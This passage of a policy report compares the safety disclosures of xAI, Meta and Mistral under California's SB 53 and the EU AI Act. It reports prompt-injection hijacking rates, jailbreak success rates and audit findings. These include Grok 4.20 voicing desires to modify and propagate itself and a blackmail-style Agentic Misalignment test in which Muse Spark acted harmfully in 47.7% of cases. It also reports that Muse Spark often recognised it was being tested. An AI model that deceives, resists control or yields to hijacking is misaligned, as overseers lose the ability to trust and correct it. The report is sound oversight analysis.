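| Outside testers | Unnamed; tested hacking | Unnamed; tested refusals, deception and scheming |
| Safeguards | Refusal instructions in the system prompt; filters for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child abuse material | Refusal training; penalties for harmful behaviour during training; a filter for biological and chemical knowledge |

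Grok 4.20 did much worse on two of these tests. AgentHarm asks a model to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, and AgentDojo tests whether hostile instructions hidden in a model's tools can take control of it. The hijacking rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 33%. xAI printed Grok 4's scores beside Grok 4.20's for honesty, sabotage and weapons knowledge, but not for these two tests, so readers have to find the older card to see the decline. In the accompanying text, xAI wrote that its safety training could "greatly improve" the system's resistance to attack. It had already used the same sentence for Grok 4.1, which had a hijacking rate of 5% or less.

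xAI copied at least one other passage without updating it. It wrote that Grok 4.20 performed worse than the human baseline on a genetic-cloning test, as Grok 4.1 had. The results in the same card show Grok 4.20 ahead, at 67% to 60%.

The two scores of 0% for harmful chat requests are not strictly comparable. xAI wrote in the Grok 4 card that it had used thousands of requests in six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had run only the English requests for its earlier cards, and it disclosed the mistake.

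The automated audit is the most valuable addition. xAI built its audit tool on Petri, a program developed at Anthropic. The tool turns handwritten ideas into detailed scenarios that put pressure on the model, and the auditors count how often it misbehaves. Grok 4.20 acted against its user's interests in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of scenarios, up from 16%. xAI attributes the increase to the model following system prompts better. When asked what it would do without duties or constraints, the model expressed desires to modify itself, increase its intelligence and propagate itself.

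An audit like this is relevant to SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The law may not be why xAI ran the audit, since Anthropic had published similar tests voluntarily in May 2025.

xAI disclosed little about outside testing in either card. For Grok 4, it reported the testers' conclusion that the model's hacking ability was below that of a human professional. For Grok 4.20, it gave outside testers an early version and described the subjects they tested, but did not report what they found. SB 53 requires a summary of the extent of outside involvement, so a short statement may be enough to comply.

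The Grok 4.20 card also omits a result needed to check xAI's own limit on weapons knowledge. In tests for Grok 4.1, the filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and none for restricted chemical knowledge. When the tester added a prompt injection, the filter missed 20% of the biological requests and 12% of the chemical ones. The framework's limit is 5%, so the filter met it only for direct requests, but xAI had not specified whether attacks count. For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote only that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests".

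The honesty limit is easier to check but very lenient. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 lied on 49% of the MASK questions, and xAI could still release it because the limit was 50%.

### Longer cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6

xAI's cards have grown from eight pages for Grok 4.20 to 41 for Grok 4.6. Most of the added material is about capabilities. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), about 20 pages cover coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search, and 11 cover safety. xAI describes the card's primary purpose as detailing what the model can do.

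xAI has broadened some of its safety testing. The newer cards have separate results for self-harm, child safety and long attempts to break the safeguards. xAI also reported some results that got worse. On the StrongREJECT set of attacks, the share of requests that the model wrongly answered rose from 1.5% for Grok 4.5 to 3.9% for Grok 4.6.

The tests most relevant to loss of control became narrower. Neither of the newer cards contains the sabotage audit that xAI ran on Grok 4.20. Both still cover honesty and sycophancy, but xAI now grades the honesty test so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate of 0.67% is therefore not comparable with Grok 4.20's 27%.

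xAI has also revised these cards soon after publishing them. In the first version of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), it gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of zero on a hacking test because the model had refused to take part. Six days later, xAI replaced the zero with Anthropic's own figure of 78.1% for the model without safeguards. The revision also changed the description of a test of weapons-related knowledge. xAI had first written that it ran the test with safeguards on, and now wrote that it had run it without them, yet the scores were identical. Readers need to know which is correct, because safeguards can hide what a model is capable of. The Grok 4.6 card at least has a changelog, which lists corrections to four sets of results within five days.

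### Whether xAI's thresholds are binding

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, so the thresholds were effectively non-binding. The institute's evidence ended on 3 June, so it was assessing the December framework. xAI had called its two limits acceptance criteria for deployment, but had also written that the benefits of a release could outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might give to trusted defenders. That exception is sensible for a restricted release, but xAI did not confine it to such cases, so the institute's criticism was fair.

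On 30 June, xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that addresses part of the criticism. The new version requires xAI to find a model's systemic risks acceptable before releasing the model to the public, and to run a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI may also reassess a model after a serious incident.

But xAI also removed both numerical limits, the names of its benchmarks and the detailed list of weapon-making steps. It refers to "risk tiers" without defining any, so the public knows that xAI will not release a model with unacceptable risks but cannot tell which risks it considers unacceptable. The company may have defined the tiers in a confidential version for the AI Office.

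Removing the numerical limits from xAI's framework also makes SB 53 harder to enforce. A large frontier developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework. California's Attorney General could have compared Grok's published dishonesty rate with the old limit of 50%, but the new framework has no figure to compare it with. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material change. The new framework gives no reasons for removing the limits, though xAI could have published them elsewhere.

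In the model card for Grok 4.6, xAI wrote that the model scored below the safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge in xAI's framework, but the framework contains no scores. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a practical virology test on which human experts averaged about 22%. A year earlier, xAI had called biology its "area of highest concern" when Grok 4 scored 60% on the text-only part of the same test. In the Grok 4.5 model card, xAI described the honesty score as an indicator "rather than a pass/fail result".

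The reviewers also complained that xAI had no data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI now publishes some data on this. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% on an internal set of model-development tasks, and an earlier version spent five hours speeding up its own software and produced three changes that xAI adopted. xAI presents these results as achievements and attaches no risk threshold to them.

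### xAI's own case

xAI's *Trust & Safety* page states that the company publishes detailed cards for each frontier model, tests for safety throughout development and hires safety researchers. Former employees have described the company differently. According to The Decoder, one told The Verge that "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. The source is anonymous, and the published test results show that xAI does at least some safety work, but not how much that work influences releases.

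xAI makes a more specific argument in its frameworks. It considers many loss-of-control scenarios speculative and notes that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Both are reasonable warnings against relying too heavily on benchmark scores. xAI adds that Grok's presence on X lets the public see problems and the company respond quickly. The antisemitic posts of July 2025 show that the public does notice failures there, but only after they have happened. People seeking help with a weapon are also more likely to ask in private, and xAI acknowledges that private use limits what outsiders can report.

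### SpaceX and the revenue test

xAI does not publish its training compute. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported that training Grok 4 took more than ten times as much processing power as the previous version, but xAI gave no total. It describes Grok 4.5 and 4.6 as belonging to a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters. Grok 4.5's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If every parameter were active for each token, 10 trillion tokens would require:

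6 × 1.5 trillion × 10 trillion = 9 × 10^25

This estimate is slightly below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The real number of tokens could be much higher and the number of active parameters much lower, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models exceed the threshold. Better evidence that they do is the framework xAI published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, which requires one only from large frontier developers.

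xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now also trades as SpaceXAI. SpaceX earns billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and satellite internet, so the merger removed any doubt that xAI meets the $500 million test. It may have made little legal difference, because Musk already controlled both companies, which made them affiliates under SB 53.

### The Code of Practice and Grok 4.5's training summary

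Sources appear to conflict on whether xAI signed the EU's Code of Practice. Maynard reports that xAI stated in its training summary for Grok 4.5 that it had not signed, but the European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories includes xAI for the Safety and Security chapter only. These can both be true if xAI was referring to the copyright chapter, which it had not signed. It made the statement while explaining that it respects website owners' opt-outs directly, which is a copyright matter. The June 2026 framework fits this reading, since it uses the safety chapter's terms and covers the same four risks.

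The summary for Grok 4.5 was xAI's first. Maynard had found it by 23 July 2026, nine days after the date of the model card and before the Commission could issue fines. xAI published it much sooner than OpenAI published its summary for GPT-5.2, which was more than seven months late. But xAI had already released Grok 4.1 and 4.20 without summaries after the duty began. xAI says it started training Grok 4.1 in May 2025, eight months after Grok 4, which suggests that Grok 4.1 was a separate model. If so, and if xAI offered it in the EU, it needed a summary in 2025.

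xAI chose the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and reported using all six types of data source. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* had found no information on how xAI acquired the data for Grok 3, but the company had listed general kinds of training data in its model cards since August 2025.

### California's training-data law and the Attorney General

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites. At the end of December 2025, xAI sued in federal court to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

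xAI published a disclosure under AB 2013 anyway, at the end of its December framework. It is about a page long and covers every model from Grok 1 to Grok 4.1. xAI wrote that the training data contained "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" and came from the public internet, other companies, users, contractors and its own systems. It named no datasets or websites. It is hard to see which trade secrets a competitor could learn from so general a statement, though a stricter reading of the law could require much more detail.

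None of these documents shows the current status of the lawsuit or whether the Attorney General has taken any public action under SB 53. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under that law, so xAI's critics cannot ask a court to fine the company for omitting results or setting vague thresholds.

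## Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta is a borderline case. It published papers and model cards for its Llama models, and one paper included detailed risk tests, but it had no regular system card until 2026. It then released Muse Spark, a closed model, and published a safety report of about 158 pages. Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, the EU duties began, SB 53 took effect, Meta kept the weights of its main model private, and new people took charge of its AI work.

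### The risk tests for Llama 3

Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3 was closer to a system card than anything the company released with Llama 4. The paper included two "uplift" studies, which measure whether a model makes people better at planning or carrying out an attack.

In the cybersecurity study, 62 Meta employees, half of them novices, first tried a hacking challenge using only the internet. They then tried a similar challenge using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with only the internet and some with Llama 3 as well. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either study. Studies this small can miss a modest effect, but readers could see what Meta had tried and what it found.

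### What Llama 4's model card left out

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 with a model card but no technical paper. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes the card's training figures: about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, 7.38 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips, and 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Meta named Facebook, Instagram and its chatbot, Meta AI, as sources of user data, but it did not name any public dataset or any company that had licensed data to it.

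The safety part is much less detailed. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, Meta wrote that it regularly ran adversarial tests and paid special attention to weapons of mass destruction, child safety and cyberattacks. Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but published no scores to support this. For chemical and biological weapons, it described the kind of evaluation it had used but gave no result.

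ConductAtlas notes that the card also made developers who build on Llama 4 responsible for safety testing. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists filters that Meta supplied for them, such as Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. Meta cannot control how other companies use a downloaded model, so sharing some responsibility with them is reasonable. But those companies also needed to know how dangerous the model was without the filters, and Meta was in the best position to tell them.

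Meta's capability claims for Llama 4 also had to be read with caution. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey, separates the model card's benchmark results from the marketing claims in the launch announcement, which included a score for an "experimental chat" version of Maverick. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) reports that Meta tuned particular versions to do well on prominent benchmarks and then released different ones. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit".

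### The first Frontier AI Framework

Meta had published a safety framework two months before it released Llama 4. Meta (2025) dated the framework 3 February 2025 and linked it to the commitments the company had signed in Seoul, which were due a week later.

The framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta began with catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. For each outcome, it described "threat scenarios" that could lead there and the abilities a model would need to make them possible. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing the model. If a model gave significant help but did not enable a whole scenario, Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk.

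Meta set no numerical limits for this help because it considered the science of evaluation too immature, and it left the decision to a group of senior managers. Llama 4 was Meta's next major release, but Meta did not assign it a risk level in the model card, so readers could not see whether or how Meta had applied the framework to it.

### Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the EU published its Code of Practice, Meta announced that it would not sign (SiliconANGLE, *Meta won’t implement voluntary AI guidelines proposed by EU*, 2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it would hold back European companies that build on advanced models, and noted that a group of large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay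 the rules.

The complaint about scope has some basis. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code also requires every Model Report to include a forecast of the next six months of development, which the Act does not mention. But Kaplan did not say which measures he objected to, so the Commission had little to answer in detail. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker because a company that signs the Code knows which steps the regulator will accept.

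The Commission replied that companies that did not sign would have to show compliance in other ways and might face closer scrutiny. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* had predicted that providers would probably follow the Code because of this incentive. OpenAI and Mistral had already said they intended to.

Refusing to sign did not release Meta from any duty in the Act, and it mattered mostly for future models. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) gives Llama as an example of a systemic-risk model, which fits the largest Llama 3.1 model. But Scout and Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters, so their estimated training compute is about 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 operations respectively, below the European threshold.

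### The revised framework

Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. The new framework adds loss of control as a third risk area and changes what happens at each risk level.

| Risk level | Meta's response in February 2025 | Meta's response since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
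| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (now "moderate or lower") | Release | Deploy |

The new responses look weaker, but the old framework also let Meta proceed once safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta has also made the high level easier to reach in one respect, since a model now qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, even if other tools could provide the same help. The change log lists the new wording for each level without giving reasons, although Meta promises in the same document to justify its changes.

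The framework now includes some numerical targets. For example, a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test of biological weapons knowledge, and at least 40% when the requests come with typical attacks on its safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may change them. It also says that the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide on releases, and it promised to publish a "preparedness report" for each frontier model, open or closed.

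### The tests of Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is the company's first such report for one of its models. The available copy is dated 28 April 2026, but Williams wrote on 20 April that the report had come out the week before, so this copy is probably a revision. The original seems to have come out about a week after the model's launch.

The most serious finding was that Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high risk". Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the practical virology test that xAI also uses, more than twice the average for human experts. On Meta's tests of obstacles a real attacker would face, it scored 66.7% for chemical threats and 50% for biological ones. Meta then added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring of users over time, and lowered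 the rating to "moderate or lower". With these safeguards, the deployed system scored 98% on BioTIER, above the framework's 80% threshold.

Meta did not fully assess whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapon. It postponed that work because the model was available only in Meta's own products and had no API.

Meta rated the risk of cyberattacks as moderate or lower even without safeguards. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the CyBench hacking challenges on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of the more realistic scenarios in another test.

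The results on loss of control are less reassuring. One test, Agentic Misalignment, uses invented workplace scenarios similar to the one in which Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail. Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework's example limit for this test is 50%, and it applies only to models with certain capabilities. Meta could therefore release a model that misbehaved in almost half the cases without violating its framework. Meta considered the risk acceptable because Muse Spark lacked the skills to evade monitoring or work independently for long periods.

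Muse Spark was also easier to manipulate than its closest competitors. Hijacking attempts on AgentDojo succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 2% against GPT-5.4 and 0.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Meta noted that its chatbot did not yet have the outside tools that most of these attacks need.

Meta gave no figures for the ordinary harms covered by its content rules, such as violence and risks to children. It wrote only that the chatbot met internal limits based partly on competitors' systems. This is a large gap because the chatbot reaches users of Facebook and Instagram.

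### Outside testing and later versions

Meta gave Apollo Research a near-final version of Muse Spark. Apollo found that the model recognised tests more often than any other it had examined, so its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real users. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. The model's output expressed suspicion of being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2% of those from Meta's private ones, so its good scores on public alignment tests deserve less trust than the private results.

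Other outsiders tried to break the safeguards and found a handful of working attacks, most of which Meta fixed in its chatbot before launch. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes PropensityBench, a test of how models behave under pressure. Meta also used this test, but its own staff ran it, so it does not count as outside testing.

Meta continued to publish reports in the following months. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and Meta assigned this mode the same risk levels. In July, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) accompanied an updated model that outside developers could use through an API.

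| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (CyBench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Successful hijacking attempts (AgentDojo) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Harmful acts (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Successful attempts to break safeguards (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2% | 0.5% |

Meta published the old results beside the new ones, including those that made the model look more dangerous. It could no longer rule out a "high" cyber risk before safeguards. Some of the old figures differ from those in the first report, where Muse Spark 1.0 had a failure rate of 44.6% on StrongREJECT v2, so comparisons within a single report are more reliable. In the summary of its chemical and biological results, Meta repeated the high rating for known types of weapon but gave no separate conclusion about new types, even though the model now had an API.

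Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page shows that two more versions followed. Under the framework, an update needs its own report only if it uses substantially more compute, materially increases a dangerous capability or crosses a risk threshold. Meta decides whether an update meets any of these conditions.

### The training summary

The safety report covers risk, and a separate document, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), covers Muse Spark's training data. The summary lists Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider and 8 April 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market. Meta answered "No" when asked whether it had signed the Code, but it still completed the official template, as the Act requires.

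The summary is marked as version 2 and dated 8 July. It covers data collected up to June 2026, some of it too late to have trained the model released in April. Meta probably revised it for Muse Spark 1.1, which came out a day later. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) could not find the first version, so it is unclear whether Meta met the April deadline. Meta seems to have been on time for its image generator, because its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image is dated one day before that model entered the market.

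Meta disclosed little in the Muse Spark summary. It described text, images, video and audio with the same sentence and gave the size of each category as more than 10 trillion tokens. The template has fields for large public datasets and the main websites crawled. Meta named no datasets, and for the websites it linked to a general page about its crawlers.

### Llama 4 and Muse Spark compared

| Item | Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
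|---|---|---|
| Main document | Model card | Safety report of about 158 pages |
| Model size | 17 billion active parameters | No chapter on size or architecture |
| Training data | About 22 or 40 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens for each type of data |
| Computation | 7.38 million chip-hours | A comparison with Llama 4 only |
| Risk areas | Weapons of mass destruction, child safety, cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
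| Risk-test scores | None | Dozens, with competitors' scores |
| Risk level | None | High before safeguards for chemical and biological weapons; moderate or lower after |
| Outside testing | Unnamed experts consulted | Apollo Research and others, with some results |
| EU training summary | Not due until August 2027 | Published; later version available |
| Weights | Available to download | Closed |

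Meta disclosed far more about risk for Muse Spark than for Llama 4, but less about how it built the model. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, but this does not show how much compute Muse Spark used.

### Whether the laws explain the change

Meta's new framework names neither SB 53 nor the AI Act. It refers only to "evolving regulatory requirements" as one possible reason to publish a report. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) attributes the new measures to the growing abilities of the company's models and mentions no law.

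The wording of the framework nevertheless suggests that Meta's lawyers had read both. Like SB 53, it defines a frontier model partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 2025 introduction defined such models by capability alone. Meta now promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use and to explain its redactions, both of which SB 53 requires. It is also preparing a channel for employees to report anonymously, and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists whistleblower protections among SB 53's main duties.

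Meta also seems to have borrowed selectively from the European Code, which it refused to sign. Meta will review its framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been "materially undermined". The Code uses almost the same test. But Meta left out harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories must examine.

The law only partly explains Meta's disclosures. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but Meta's change log shows no revision of the framework until April. It is also unclear whether the law required a report on Muse Spark, because Meta has not said whether training exceeded 10^26 operations. In the safety report, Meta cited the model's capabilities as the reason for treating it as a frontier model. Even if SB 53 applied, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments would have been enough, and no provision required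 Meta to publish results on flattery, hallucination or the model's personality.

### Closed weights and new leadership

With Muse Spark, Meta stopped releasing the weights of its main models, which *Life After Llama* calls a pivot. Outside researchers could download and test Llama 4 themselves, but they can reach Muse Spark only through Meta's products or API, which gives Meta more reason to publish its own results. Closed weights also made the release easier to justify, because Meta's safeguards include monitoring that it could not impose on a downloaded copy, and it did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model to remove its refusals.

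Meta published its uplift studies for Llama 3, which also had open weights, so open weights cannot fully explain the thin model card for Llama 4. The change to closed weights better explains why Meta left out details of Muse Spark's design, since users no longer need them to run the model.

The third explanation is that Meta had a new team. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Chief AI Officer. By August his group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had recruited more than 50 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, according to Williams. The group's safety team wrote the Muse Spark report. Several of the tests used in the report, including MASK, FORTRESS and PropensityBench, came from research that Scale AI took part in. The new staff also had to repair Meta's reputation after the dispute over Llama 4's benchmarks.

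This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody at Meta has publicly credited Wang's team with the decision to publish. But the new leadership best explains the report's length and range, which go well beyond what either law requires, while SB 53 better explains the framework's new procedures. Meta has promised to apply the same standards to open models, so its next open-weight frontier model would help show how much closed weights mattered, apart from the new leadership and the law.

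## Mistral under European law

Mistral AI, based in Paris, is Europe's leading AI developer. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign. Yet Meta has published a 158-page safety report, and Mistral is not known to have published a comparable one. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last in its July 2026 index and called this a "European dissonance", since the EU leads in regulating AI safety.

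Part of the explanation is that the stricter publication rules are in California's SB 53, and Mistral's models are almost certainly too small to be covered by it. Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. European law does cover Mistral, but it requires developers to send most safety documents to the AI Office rather than publish them. The Code's publication clause may not yet have applied to any Mistral model.

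### What Mistral published before August 2025

When the EU duties began, Mistral's flagship was Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025. The company announced it in a blog post with 14 benchmark results, including 92.1% on the coding test HumanEval. It also reported that human judges preferred Medium 3 to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on 82% of coding tasks.

Stanford CRFM found no risk-test results, no list of the risks Mistral had considered and no risk thresholds. Mistral did not disclose whether outsiders had tested Medium 3 before release, or the model's size, architecture and training hardware. Some details appeared only in other documents, such as a paper on Magistral, Mistral's reasoning model, which revealed that Medium 3 had a separate component for reading images.

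Mistral's published safety material was general. Mistral offered customers a moderation service that detects nine kinds of harmful text. This can help a customer filter Medium 3's output but does not show how the model behaves without the filter. Mistral also joined a child safety initiative led by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human, pledging to test its models during development for their ability to produce child abuse material and to publish reports on its progress. Stanford CRFM counted the pledge as broad information about a risk that did not describe particular safeguards.

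Mistral stated on its help page that it did not discuss its training datasets and kept both the data and the "training logic" proprietary, even for its open-source models. Its terms of service allowed it to train on the conversations of some chatbot users, including those on free accounts, unless they opted out. The terms did not show whether Mistral had used such conversations for Medium 3.

### The Mistral 3 models and their late summaries

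Mistral released the Mistral 3 family on 2 December 2025, four months after the EU duties began. The family consists of Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, and three small models called Ministral 3, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All have open weights under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*.

Mistral documented Large 3 better than Medium 3. Its model card, *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, described the architecture, the supported languages and the hardware needed to run the model. Red Hot Cyber reported that technical documentation and an "AI Governance Hub" were also online at launch. The Act does not require technical documentation to be public, so Mistral did more than the law required here.

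The documentation for Large 3 included a short paragraph on training data, which Open Future reproduced. Mistral wrote that it had used public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and users' inputs and outputs from products such as its chatbot, Le Chat. This disclosure departed from Mistral's policy of not discussing its training data, but it gave far less information than the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) calls for.

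Even this paragraph did not reach everyone who looked for the information. NVIDIA's *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a page for developers who use the model through NVIDIA, lists the training data as "Undisclosed". The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open models are, records no information on the pre-training or fine-tuning data.

On the day of the release, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of "open-washing", meaning presenting a model as open source while withholding its data. He argued that without documented data nobody could properly evaluate the model's performance or test whether it complied with the law. This slightly overstates the problem, because anyone can download the weights and run safety tests. But outsiders cannot use the weights to check whether Mistral respected publishers' opt-outs, and they cannot easily tell whether benchmark questions were in the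 training data.

Open Future suggested two reasons why Mistral, Google and OpenAI had all left out their summaries. Each may have been waiting for another company to publish the first complete one. They may also have been reluctant to confirm that they all train on much the same public material.

The timing of Mistral's summaries fits the first reason. Its summary for Ministral 3 3B is marked version 1 and gives 31 July 2025 as its last update, four months before the model's release. The year is almost certainly a slip for 2026, which the AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) records instead. Mistral therefore finished the summary almost eight months late and two days before the Commission could issue fines. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-5.2 one day earlier.

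The lab found that Mistral mostly followed the template's structure but left out the list of crawled domains and a full list of large public datasets.

Mistral might have been able to defend the delay by arguing that Ministral 3 was only a new version of an older model and so had until August 2027. It states in the summary that Ministral 3 3B builds on Mistral Small 3.1, which it released in March 2025. But it gave 2 December 2025 as the date Ministral 3 entered the market, which suggests that the ordinary deadline applied.

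The table shows what the AI Accountability Lab had found for Mistral's models by early December 2026.

| Model | Release | Training summary |
|---|---|---|
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Not due until August 2027 |
| Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | Found |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 2 December 2025 | Found |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | Missing |
| Devstral Small | Several versions since May 2025 | Missing |
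| Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | Found |
| Large 4 | Preview 6 October 2026; weights 29 October 2026 | On none of the lab's lists |

The Devstral models are designed for coding. Mistral does not specify which version of Devstral Small it means, and the earliest would fall under the 2027 deadline. Mistral should already have published a summary for Devstral 2, unless it built the model on an older one or covered it in another summary.

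Small 4 also has a summary, although NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* still lists how Mistral collected the training data as "Undisclosed". TestingCatalog (2026) reported the model's release in March, but no summary from Mistral was known until August.

Large 4's absence from the lists is harder to interpret because the lab may not have checked the model yet. Mistral could have published a summary that the lab hasn't recorded. If customers in the EU could use the preview, the summary was due on 6 October, not when the weights came out.

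### Medium 3 and Large 4 compared

Mistral first offered Large 4 through an API, as described in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, and released an improved version for download three weeks later. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) dates the second release to 29 October.

| Item | Medium 3, May 2025 | Large 4, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main public document | Launch announcement | Two launch announcements |
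| Size | Not disclosed | 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion active |
| Training data | Nothing | More than 160 languages |
| Training hardware | Nothing | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in Mistral's European data centres |
| Capability results | 14 benchmark results | Coding, cybersecurity, finance, law and image tests |
| Risk-test results | None | Refusal rate for malicious cyber requests |
| Testers before release | Not disclosed | Cybersecurity companies, "vetted partners" and state authorities |
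| Safety framework | None found | None found |
| Weights | Closed | Available to download |

Mistral disclosed much more about how it built Large 4, but only slightly more about risk. The trade publication LeMagIT wrote in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) that releasing the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and faults.

The main safety result that Mistral AI reports in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* is that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public tests. Mistral measured 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The result is useful but covers only one of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to examine. It also describes the model as released, and someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to refuse less.

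The risk the model would pose without its refusals therefore matters more than it would for a closed model. Large 4 solved 93% of the CyBench hacking challenges, about the same share as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 posed a "high" cyber risk before safeguards. The two companies may have run the test differently, and one benchmark is not enough to determine a model's risk level. But Mistral released Large 4's weights without explaining in its announcements what level of risk it would accept, whereas Meta published its reasoning about Muse Spark 1.1 even though it did not release the weights.

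Mistral took some care over the release. In the three weeks between the preview and the download, it gave selected testers a version with less moderation and more hacking ability. This was sensible, because that version is closer to what an attacker could make from the weights. Testers' published comments are mainly about the model's value to defenders. The consulting firm Booz Allen, for example, praised its ability to find flaws in source code at a reasonable cost.

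### What the Code asks Mistral to publish

A signatory without a systemic-risk model has nothing to do under the Code's safety chapter. Once it has one, the text published by the Future of Life Institute sets these deadlines:

| Document | Reader | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Office | Approved within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before it goes on the market; sent within five business days of approval |
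| Model Report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, with up to 15 more business days in some cases |
| Summary of the framework | Public, where necessary | None stated |
| Summary of the Model Report | Public, where necessary | None stated |

The public summary of a Model Report must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level. A signatory need not publish this summary for a model at least as safe as one already assessed. It is also exempt from publishing a summary of its framework, but only if all its models qualify.

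If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral would struggle to argue that a public summary is unnecessary. Companies can run the model on their own machines, where Mistral cannot monitor or withdraw it, so they and outside researchers are best placed to notice problems. They need to know which dangers Mistral found and which safeguards depend on Mistral's own service. The Code already lets Mistral remove details, which addresses the reasonable worry that they would help attackers.

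### Why Mistral has published no safety report

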